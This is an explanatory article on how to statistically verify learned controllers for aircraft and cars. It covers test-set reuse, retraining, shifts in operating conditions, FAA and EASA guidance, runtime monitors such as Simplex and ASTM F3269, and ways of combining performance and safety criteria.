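With the limit at 5%, the car completed a lap in 76.4 seconds, compared with 244.9 seconds when the software kept the original friction range throughout. The special manoeuvres accounted for only 0.7 seconds of that saving, since the lap took 77.1 seconds when the software learned from ordinary driving alone.

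A second experiment on a slippery track, with friction fixed at 0.45, shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions. After 0.3 seconds, the software had narrowed the friction range to between 0.45 and 0.579. The researchers then varied the limit.

| Permitted failure probability | Failures in 1,000 simulations of the chosen plan | Upper bound | Next eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.71% | No violation |
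| 5% | 22 | 4.1% | Tyre forces exceeded the limit |
| 10% | 66 | 9.4% | Tyre forces exceeded the limit |

Naveed and colleagues consider these results consistent with the permitted risks. Bad luck could explain them, but the simulations drew friction evenly from the whole range, while the real track's friction was at the slippery end. If all 22 simulated failures came from the lowest 2.2% of the range, the plan would fail 2.2% of the time on average but every time on this track.

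The guarantee also covers only one replanning step. If a car replanned once a second during a 76-second lap and each plan independently carried the full 5% risk, the car would have a 98% chance of at least one failure in that lap.

### Using the same test set again

The theorem used for the racing car requires the software to make its plans independently of the simulations that test them. Developers often break the equivalent rule for learned controllers by testing on a fixed set of scenarios, retraining after a failure and testing on the same set again.

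The effect of reusing the same test landings depends on what the developer learns from each test. Suppose a developer allows up to 20 rounds on one set of simulated landings, and learns after each failed round only that the network failed. The sequence of versions is then the same whichever landings caused the failures, so the correction has to cover only 20 candidates, and 597 landings are enough. If each failed test instead returns one of nine grades, and the developer adjusts the training accordingly, the twentieth version could be any of 9^19 networks. Over all 20 rounds there are about 1.5 × 10^18 possible candidates, and correcting for them takes 4,464 landings.

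If the developer can see exactly which landings failed, the number of possible reports doubles with every landing added to the set, so this calculation gives no guarantee no matter how large the set is. She could train the network on the failed landings until it passed, without improving it on any other landings.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) that if developers change the data or the training because of poor test results, the test set may no longer be valid, and they may need a new, independent one. Keeping development and verification data apart, as in the runway study, therefore works only until the verification results influence the next version. A simulator can supply new landings for every round, but 20 rounds give 20 chances to pass, so the Šidák correction still applies.

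### What a new version inherits

Suppose the runway network completes 3 million simulated landings without leaving the runway, which supports a limit of one in a million. The developer then retrains it to do better at night. Under the same conditions, the new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two behave differently, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + chance that the two behave differently

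If the old and new versions of the controller behave differently in 1% of landings, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is about 1%, so the old tests are almost useless for the new version.

Engineers who edit a hand-written program can sometimes show that a change affects only one function. Retraining usually adjusts all of a network's weights, so nearly every command changes a little. To keep relying on the old test results, the developer would have to assume that these small changes never turn a safe landing into an unsafe one. That assumption is hardest to believe for landings that were already nearly unsafe.

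Replaying recorded flights through the new version can show that some earlier test results still apply. As long as the new version issues exactly the same commands as the old one, the aircraft would have followed the same path, and the recorded outcome applies to both versions. After the first different command, the recording no longer shows what the camera would have captured.

An assessor could instead assume that retraining probably did no harm. If she is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. The 90% needs its own evidence, for example from earlier updates. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, she would ignore that 90% confidence and start the count again.

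Restarting the count with each new version would leave a fleet with much less evidence about each one. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026. If the company had released a new version every month and counted its miles separately, each version would have had about 15 million miles. Even without a death, that would show only that the fatality rate was below about 20 per 100 million miles, 18 times the American average.

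### When situations become more or less common

A controller can stay the same while its work changes. Let *a*(*x*) be how often situation *x* occurs in the tests, *b*(*x*) how often it occurs in the new operation, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the controller fails in it. If no situation becomes more than *k* times as frequent, then *b*(*x*) ≤ *k* *a*(*x*) for every *x*, and

new failure probability = Σ *b*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≤ *k* Σ *a*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = *k* × old failure probability

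If an airline increases its share of night landings from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, night landings become ten times as common. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability, supported by 2,995 landings with the old mix of day and night landings, then becomes 1 in 100. Without more information, the limit cannot be lower, because the true failure probability does rise tenfold if every failure happens at night. Keeping the limit at 1 in 1,000 would take 29,956 landings with the old mix.

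Testing day and night separately is more efficient. If the network completes 2,995 landings by day and another 2,995 by night, the airline can claim a limit of 1 in 1,000 for any mixture of the two. This needs no Šidák correction because the network has to pass both tests, whereas only one of the 20 candidates had to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure in each situation stays the same, so the situations have to be specific. If the new night flights go to a rainier airport, night landings on a wet runway may have become 50 times as common, which would make *k* 50.

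For a situation that never occurs in the tests, *a*(*x*) is zero and no value of *k* is large enough. The controller might fail every time in that situation without affecting the test result. If such situations make up a share *s* of the new operation, and no other situation becomes more than *k* times as frequent, the limit becomes *s* plus *k* times the old limit. An airline that tested only in summer and then makes 2% of its landings on snow can't claim a failure probability below 2%, however many summer landings it adds to the tests.

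Very rare situations are almost as troublesome. Suppose one landing in 100,000 is on ice. A test of 2,995 landings has a 97% chance of including none, which is acceptable while ice stays that rare. If the airline opens a northern route and ice becomes 1,000 times as common, the old limit of 1 in 1,000 rises to 1, so the test no longer rules out any failure rate.

### Controllers that change their own conditions

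If a new version of the runway network corrects more sharply, the aircraft reaches positions that the old version never produced. Trials of the complete closed loop include those positions, but recordings made with the old version don't.

People also change how they use a controller once they have seen it work. Suppose the runway network fails once in 100,000 easy landings and once in 1,000 difficult ones. During testing, 1% of the landings pilots hand over are difficult, so the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. Because the network performs well for a year, pilots trust it more, and 20% of the landings they hand over are now difficult. The overall failure rate rises to about 21 in 100,000, although neither the software nor the weather has changed.

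In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect such changes after deployment. Counting difficult situations can reveal a change much sooner than waiting for failures. In the example, 100 landings would include about 20 difficult ones instead of the expected 1, while the next failure might not occur for thousands of landings.

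### Fixed and changing systems in American guidance

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer may train an update on data collected from a learned system in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA recognizes that this limits how often manufacturers can update, and wants future methods to match the assurance effort to the revision.

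Before approval, developers also have to consider the range of conditions a learned system will meet over its whole life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA intends to handle the change through the same continuing safety programme it uses for conventional equipment.

A system that keeps learning while in use may produce a new version every second, so nobody can approve each one. The developer has to show that the learning process is safe or build safety checks into the operation, as Naveed and colleagues did by testing every new plan. The FAA says such systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave these systems a lower priority and expected them to stay at an early stage of research for more than three years.

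The FAA is starting with individual, low-risk projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the regulations. A bad suggestion is much less dangerous than a bad steering command, because the pilot decides whether to follow it.

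### Generalization in European guidance

EASA began with general guidance instead of individual projects. Its 2024 concept paper asks developers to quantify how well a model generalizes, meaning how closely its error on new data will match its error on the training data. A generalization bound gives an upper limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability, if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

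One example in the paper depends on the model's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that models of its kind can sort into two classes in every possible way. After training on *n* examples, the gap has probability at least 1 − *δ* of being smaller than

√[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

For a small network with a VC dimension of 2,000, a VC bound would require about 248 million training pictures to show with 95% confidence that the average error on new pictures is within 0.01 of the training error. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large, and it allows developers to use a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 new pictures are enough for the same margin, whatever the size of the network. But both methods concern average error, so they can't establish a failure rate of one in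 a billion, and they don't cover a change of conditions.

EASA therefore also asks for tests at the edges of the permitted operating conditions, with unfamiliar inputs, and with inputs designed to mislead the model. These tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an average, but they don't give a failure probability.

Under the 2024 paper, EASA does not currently accept components trained on labelled data at the two highest assurance levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. This rules out the use Paul and colleagues propose for the runway network. EASA accepts components trained on unlabelled data only at the lowest level that still involves a safety effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that certification does not carry over automatically when an approved model is moved to a different computer, so the developer must work out which objectives to check again.

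### Rules and standards in 2026

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers systems trained on labelled or unlabelled data that assist people or work with them under supervision. EASA will cover reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, but its September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists only the first proposal.

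On June 3, 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. This draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint industry standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft, with publication targeted for December 31, 2026. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard, targeted for June 2027.

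That gap matters for learned controllers, many of which are trained by reinforcement learning. A developer who trains on a fixed set of labelled pictures can check whether the set contains enough night landings. In reinforcement learning, the controller's actions determine which situations it practises, and the mix of situations changes as it improves. A controller that learns early to avoid the runway's edge may get little practice at recovering from it.

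## Can a runtime monitor carry the safety claim?

A runtime monitor checks the learned controller during operation and can override it, usually by switching to a simpler fallback controller, so recovery from danger need not depend on the learned controller's training. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback separately, which can reduce the testing needed for a strict safety limit from millions of hours to thousands. That reduction depends on testing the monitor in the right situations.

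The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) as a way to upgrade factory and defence software while the machine keeps running. They separated safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications, such as how closely a machine follows its target. In their demonstration, a computer balanced a pendulum while audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software. They reported that these changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

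Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the others without having to determine whether they are the right ones. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the much older Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

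The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

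### One control cycle

The standards organization ASTM has written a standard for such designs, F3269, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). With the runway network as the unverified controller, one cycle would work as follows:

1. An input manager discards impossible sensor readings, such as a heading of 400 degrees, and checks that the rest are consistent.
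2. The network proposes a steering command.
3. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the proposed command or both with a trigger threshold.
4. Within the threshold, a switch passes on the network's command. Beyond it, the monitor selects a fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function, and the switch passes on the fallback's command instead.
5. The aircraft moves and the sensors take new readings. Once the aircraft is back within the threshold, the monitor may return control to the network.

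The threshold has to leave enough room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If a car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and takes *τ* seconds to respond, the monitor must act while the distance to the wall is still at least

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², this is 27 m.

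F3269 also allows the aircraft to use the unverified controller only in conditions where engineers have established that a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, add in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance that the unverified controller would have needed. For the runway network, whose failures Paul and colleagues rate as catastrophic, that is the highest level. The strictest requirements therefore apply to the monitor and fallback instead of the neural network, and engineers may be able to meet them because these components are simpler.

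### Multiplying two limits

Suppose a learned controller creates a dangerous state at most once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that the monitor misses at most one in 10,000 of these states, where a miss means that an unsafe event follows, either because the monitor acted too late or because the fallback could not recover. The combined limit is

1/1,000 per hour × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

The FAA limits hazardous failures to about one per 10 million flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a controller and its monitor together meet this limit takes about 3,000 hours in which the controller enters no dangerous state, and about 30,000 dangerous states in which the monitor misses none. If a tester can stage a dangerous state every minute, the 30,000 take 500 hours. Testing the complete system directly would take about 30 million hours.

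If both bounds have 95% confidence, their chances of error can add up to 10%, so the combined limit has at least 90% confidence. Raising the confidence of each bound to 97.5% brings the combined confidence back to at least 95%. This takes about 3,700 hours and 36,900 dangerous states, which is still far less than direct testing requires.

This calculation doesn't need the controller and the monitor to fail independently, unlike the multiplication of failure rates that Butler and Finelli criticized. Its second factor is the chance that the monitor misses a dangerous state *given* that this controller has created it, so it already includes any tendency of the two to fail together.

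### Dangerous states of the right kind

If the controller creates one dangerous state in 1,000 hours, waiting for 30,000 of them takes 30 million hours, as long as direct testing. Testing the monitor saves time only if dangerous states can be produced faster, in a simulator or by staging them. This shortcut is valid only if the monitor misses those states at least as often as it misses the ones the controller itself produces.

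Suppose the runway network and its monitor both rely on cameras. A tester steers the aircraft towards the edge of the runway 30,000 times in ordinary conditions, and the monitor catches it every time. Low sun would blind the monitor, but it occurs in only one trial in 100,000, so there is a 74% chance that none of the trials includes it. The claim of at most one miss in 10,000 is correct for ordinary conditions. But low sun also causes the network to make errors, so it is much more common among the dangerous states that the network creates than in the tester's trials. The table assumes that the monitor misses all the dangerous states in low sun and no others.

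| Share of the network's dangerous states that occur in low sun | Actual rate of unsafe events |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 hours |

In the last row, unsafe events are 5,000 times as frequent as the claimed limit, although both tests were carried out correctly.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse software checkers in general and show that the share of failures a checker catches depends on the faults in the main program and the demands on it. If either changes, that share can in principle take any value from 0 to 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely.

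Improving the main controller can therefore make the whole system less safe. Suppose retraining halves how often the controller enters a dangerous state, to once in 2,000 hours, but raises the share of those states that occur in low sun from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Unsafe events become 50 times as frequent, at one in 200,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage of runtime monitors that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. That is true if the monitor has a proof covering every possible command, but a miss rate measured with the old controller may not hold for the new one.

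A tester can reduce the problem by testing each kind of dangerous state separately, as with day and night landings. But she has to know which kinds exist, and 3,000 hours without a dangerous state give her no examples. Even if a fleet later records ten real dangerous states, all of kinds she has tested, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that untested kinds make up less than 26% of dangerous states.

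### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace the miss rate with a different quantity. They consider a monitor so simple that it may contain no relevant faults at all, for example because software generated it automatically from a formal specification. A perfect monitor catches every failure of the main controller, so an undetected failure requires an imperfect monitor. If the controller fails at rate *F* and the monitor has probability *P* of being imperfect, then

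rate of undetected failures ≤ *F* × *P*

Unlike a miss rate, *P* does not depend on which failures the controller produces, so a tester need not reproduce them in the right proportions. But the result is an average over all the monitors the same development process might have produced. If *F* is one failure per 1,000 hours and *P* is one in 1,000, the average is one undetected failure per million hours. An imperfect monitor might miss every failure, and because the whole fleet would carry the same monitor, each aircraft would then have an undetected failure about every 1,000 hours.

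Testing can reveal that a monitor is imperfect, but passing every test can't show that *P* is one in 1,000. That figure has to come from proofs, the quality of the specification and the assessors' judgement.

### A guarantee for any proposal

Under stricter assumptions, a proof can guarantee safety whatever the network outputs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a network that replaces a slow planning program. In model predictive control, software plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. Computing each plan took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average in the paper's tests. With the network generating the plan instead, a complete decision, including the safety check, takes less than half a millisecond.

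The safety check always keeps a backup plan. This plan obeys every limit and ends in a region where a simple, known controller can keep the machine safe. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The network proposes a new plan, and the software predicts its outcome with a mathematical model of the machine.
2. The software accepts the proposal if it meets the same conditions as the backup and costs no more than the backup plus a small tolerance. The cost measures distance from the target and control effort.
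3. If the proposal fails either test, the software chooses the backup.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the chosen plan. The remaining commands, plus one from the simple controller, become the next backup.

If a plan is safe, so is any part of it that remains, and the simple controller keeps the machine safe after the plan ends. A safe backup therefore always exists, no matter how bad the network's proposals are.

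The theorem also guarantees that the machine approaches its target. Let *V* be the predicted cost of the chosen plan and *ℓ* the cost of the current step. The next backup costs at most *V* − *ℓ*, and the tolerance adds at most *ηℓ*, where *η* is a fixed fraction below 1. So

*V* (next) ≤ *V* − (1 − *η*)*ℓ*

Since *V* can't fall below zero, the costs of the steps must shrink towards zero, which happens only as the machine approaches the target.

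Clement and colleagues use statistics only to measure how useful the network is. With 3,000 simulated runs per network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. For the robot arm, they can claim with 95% confidence that the software uses at least 94.3% of the proposals on average, and that the total cost differs from the slow planner's by at most 2.8% on average.

The theorem applies to the nominal model, in which the machine moves exactly as the equations predict and the sensors measure its state exactly. The tests simulated the machine with the same equations, so they could not reveal errors in them. The proof also needs a region where the simple controller is safe. The researchers established such a region for the vehicle and the robot arm, but for the quadcopter and the chain of masses they only checked it numerically at many sample points. For those two,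 3,000 runs without a violation support an upper limit of about one violation per 1,000 runs, and only in simulation.

A wrong model can make a correct proof useless. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 8, it needs 102 m to stop, so a monitor that intervenes at 27 m acts too late. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, points out that physical failures can cause the same problem in a Simplex system, because the fallback was designed for an undamaged machine. Engineers can allow for a range of possible behaviour in the model, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier and more often.

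### Machines with no safe fallback

An aircraft in flight can't stop when something goes wrong, as a robot arm often can. One design in the F3269 standard ends a cargo drone's flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down away from populated places. Another, for a learning autopilot, uses the pilot as a second fallback. Neither would help the runway network when the aircraft is carrying passengers and its pilots are incapacitated. The failure announcement in Paul and colleagues' design also helps only if something else can take over the steering.

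Supporters of runtime monitors reply that a fallback only has to be safe, even if it does the job poorly. This argument works well when the safe action is much simpler than the job, as when a delivery robot stops and waits. On a runway, staying on the tarmac until the aircraft stops is most of the job, so a fallback that could do it reliably would leave little need for the network. Hobbs and colleagues accept that runtime monitors don't suit every system. F3269 forbids using the unverified controller where no fallback covers it, which protects safety but gives up some of the intended function.

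### Overrides that harm or achieve nothing

An unnecessary override can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight with a monitor that treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. While the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft actually rolled that fast. The monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

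A safety claim therefore has to account for needless overrides. If they happen once in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 overrides causes an accident, they add one accident per 10 million hours, which doubles the combined limit in the earlier example. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the controller and the fallback.

Making alarms harder to trigger can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. This condition made the warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added it to avoid false alarms.

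A monitor that overrides everything may be safe, but the learned controller contributes nothing. Clement and colleagues first tried a strict rule that rejected any plan with a higher cost than the backup. It accepted only 35.7% of proposals for the vehicle and 4.4% for the robot arm. When they added the tolerance to this rule, acceptance rose to about 98% and 97%, and the safety guarantee still held. Without any safety check, the networks violated a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs.

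A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the network is useful. The researchers also ran the machines on the backup plan alone, starting from either a good first plan or a deliberately poor one. The table shows how much higher the cost of each option was than that of the slow planner.

| Machine | Proposals used | Good first plan: backup alone | Good first plan: with network | Poor first plan: backup alone | Poor first plan: with network |
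|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 98.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 97.2% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network was valuable when the first plan was poor but hardly helped when the plan was good. With a good first plan, the robot arm performed slightly worse with the network, even though the software used 97.2% of the network's proposals. A performance test therefore has to compare the complete system, including its monitor, with the fallback alone.

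### When both components are blind

A monitor can't respond to a danger that its sensors don't show. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *M* for failures in anything that the controller and monitor share:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*

If a dirty lens on a shared camera causes an undetected failure once in 100,000 hours, the total failure rate is at least 100 times the limit of one in 10 million hours, however good the monitor is. The proof by Clement and colleagues has the same weakness, because their safety check starts from the measured state. They tested the robot arm's network with noisy measurements but without the safety check, and they say the results do not extend the guarantee to uncertain measurements.

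The usual answer is to give the monitor different sensors. A monitor for the runway network could use satellite positioning instead of a camera, so low sun would no longer affect both the network and the monitor. F3269 also requires the input manager to check data for consistency before the monitor uses them. These measures should make *M* smaller, but the developer still has to show how small it is. Testing the monitor with accurate sensor data gives no information about *M*. Direct testing would again take about 30 million hours to show that shared failures occur less than once in 10 million hours.

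## Can one criterion serve for both performance and safety?

One criterion can cover both performance and safety only if harmless and dangerous failures need to be about equally rare. For some equipment only one of the two matters, as with a seat-back screen under 14 CFR 25.1309, but most learned controllers need two criteria. Engineers have still tried to merge them by subtracting a penalty for harm from the average score, counting only runs that are both successful and safe, averaging the worst runs, or comparing the total harm with that caused by human drivers.

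### Subtracting a penalty for harm

A developer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning already has a score that rewards good work and penalizes harm, so she may want to use its average as the test criterion. Suppose controller A scores 100 on every run except one in 10,000, when it crashes and scores −10,000. Its average is

0.9999 × 100 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = 98.99

Controller B always scores 95 and never crashes. A wins, and it would still win unless a crash cost more than about 49,900.

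The crash penalty determines how many crashes good performance on other runs can offset. The better a controller performs on those runs, the more often it may crash and still pass. If the pass mark is 95, a controller that scores 100 on its other runs may crash once in 2,020 runs, but one that scores 96 may crash only once in about 10,100. A car that scores 100 on its other runs but crashes once in 102 also ranks above a parked car, which scores 0.

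*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight simple checks for flaws in such scores. The checks also apply to performance metrics. Knox and colleagues applied them to published research on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws in almost all of it.

A larger penalty doesn't solve the testing problem. In 1,000 test runs, A has a 90% chance of not crashing. Its measured average is then exactly 100, and it beats B however large the penalty is. If it crashes once, its measured average is 89.9 and it loses. For a pass mark of 95 to exclude any controller that crashes more often than once in a billion runs, the penalty would have to be about 5 billion. The tester would still need 3 billion runs without a crash to confirm that A meets that limit.

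Sometimes nobody agrees on how much extra performance would justify a given loss of safety. In the home trial of the insulin controller AIDANET, patients spent about 45 minutes more per day in the target glucose range than with their usual treatment, and 10 minutes more below it. A combined score would favour AIDANET if a minute below the range counted as much as two minutes in range, and the usual treatment if it counted as much as ten. Reporting the two measures separately lets doctors see the trade-off.

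### Counting only successful, safe runs

Under a joint criterion, a trial passes only if the controller does its job and nothing unsafe happens. A robot then gets no credit for delivering a cup if it hits someone on the way. The chance of failing a joint trial has a lower and an upper limit:

P(unsafe event) ≤ P(joint failure) ≤ P(task failure) + P(unsafe event)

If the runway network passes 95% of its landings, the first inequality shows only that it leaves the runway in at most 5% of them. The failed landings might all be harmless or all be accidents.

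The tester could instead set the joint threshold at the level that safety requires. Suppose the network may leave the runway at most once in 1,000 landings, and that it strays harmlessly beyond 1.5 m from the centre line in 2% of them. A zero-failure test takes 2,995 landings, and the network would fail it because of about 60 harmless deviations. If the safety limit were one in a billion, the network would have to stray beyond 1.5 m less than once in a billion landings.

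Counting runway departures and misses of the 1.5 m target separately over the same 2,995 landings avoids this. If the network never leaves the runway, the landings support the limit of one in 1,000. Up to roughly 130 misses would still be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the network meets the target in at least 95% of landings, and the 60 harmless misses are well below that number.

A joint criterion has little downside when the two limits are similar. If a robot arm may fail at its task in at most 1% of trials and drop objects outside its work area in at most 1%, a joint limit of 1% on trials with either failure ensures that both limits are met and is at most twice as strict as necessary.

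### Averaging the worst runs

A risk measure describes the bad end of the results. Give each run a cost *z*, such as how far a car came inside the minimum permitted distance from a wall, with negative values for runs that kept clear. The value at risk at the 90% level is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst 10%. For the worst share *α* of runs, it is the smallest value, over all choices of *t*, of

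*t* + (average of max(*z* − *t*, 0)) / *α*

The best choice of *t* is the value at risk, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst runs exceed it.

This measure ranks B above A. Crashes make up a thousandth of the worst tenth of A's runs, so those runs average 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9, compared with 95 for B. The worst hundredth of A's runs averages −1.

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) calculated both measures for six neural networks that steer a simulated model car around a corner in a hallway. The networks receive 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. The researchers simulated three versions of the scanner: one with accurate readings apart from slight noise, one with five randomly chosen readings missing for the whole run, and one modelled by a neural network trained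 on a real car's data. They ran each network 50,000 times with each scanner and calculated upper bounds with 95% confidence. The table gives these bounds in centimetres, and a positive number means the car came too close to the wall.

| Network | Accurate scanner: worst-tenth average | Lost readings: 90% value at risk | Lost readings: worst-tenth average | Learned scanner: worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
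| 1 | −8.0 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | −4.4 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| 4 | −7.9 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 6 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

With lost readings, network 4 had the best value at risk but only the third-best average over the worst tenth of runs. It fell further behind when the researchers looked at smaller shares of the worst runs, and it also did poorly with the learned scanner. The averages over its worst runs had shown a warning sign that its value at risk did not.

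A good average over the worst tenth of runs can hide rare accidents. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes 50 cm past the limit, while the rest of the worst tenth stay 10 cm clear of it. The average is then 9.4 cm clear of the limit. The tester has to look at a much smaller group of the very worst runs to detect accidents that rare, and this takes far more data.

The bound that Cleaveland and colleagues use for conditional value at risk allows for the possibility that the sample contains too few bad runs. With *N* runs and a permitted chance of error *δ*, it assumes that an extra share √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*N*)) of all runs would have the worst possible outcome. If this share is as large as the tail, the bound equals the worst possible outcome and the data have added nothing. The tester therefore needs more than

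ln(1/*δ*) / (2*α*²)

runs before the bound says anything useful. The table compares this number, at 95% confidence, with the zero-failure test for the same probability.

| Share of worst runs | Runs before the bound is informative | Runs in a zero-failure test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | about 15,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1.5 million | 2,995 |

Making the tail ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. A bound designed for extreme tails could require fewer, but ruling out a tail made up entirely of disasters would still take about as many runs as the zero-failure test. Large penalties weaken the guarantee further. After 50,000 runs without a crash, this formula would guarantee only that B's worst tenth averages at least −458, because about 5.5% of that tail is counted as scoring −10,000.

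In a second experiment, the researchers tested four networks that guide an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. They ran each one 5,000 times in a simple model and 300 times in a detailed simulator. Networks with a higher risk in the simple model also had a higher risk in the simulator, which is useful for choosing between them. But with 300 runs, about 71% of the weight in the bound on the worst tenth of outcomes falls on the assumed worst outcome, so the bound is weak evidence of how safe any network is.

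### Comparing total harm with human drivers

The single criterion usually proposed for driverless cars is that they should cause less harm than human drivers. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) argues for setting that threshold low. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the modelled conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years.

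The immediate benefit of introducing slightly safer cars is modest. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, so if cars that were 10% safer did half the driving, they would save about 1,760 lives a year. Most of the long-term benefit comes from improving the cars after they are introduced. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, which describes a model of 500 scenarios, explains that cars introduced sooner can improve sooner. The case for early introduction is weaker if developers can improve the cars as quickly in simulation and supervised tests, or if early crashes turn the public against the technology.

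A low threshold is also much harder to verify. A car with a fatality rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it is safer, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. An exact calculation gives about 710 million miles for a car with a 75% lower rate. A government that follows RAND's advice would have to allow the cars before there were enough data on deaths to confirm that they met the threshold, and rely on injuries, simulations and engineering evidence instead.

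Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks total harm is too narrow a criterion. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he accepts it as one of several important measures, but says there is too little data on severe crashes to know how autonomous vehicles will compare with human drivers. He expects people to judge each dramatic crash by whether a human driver would have done better.

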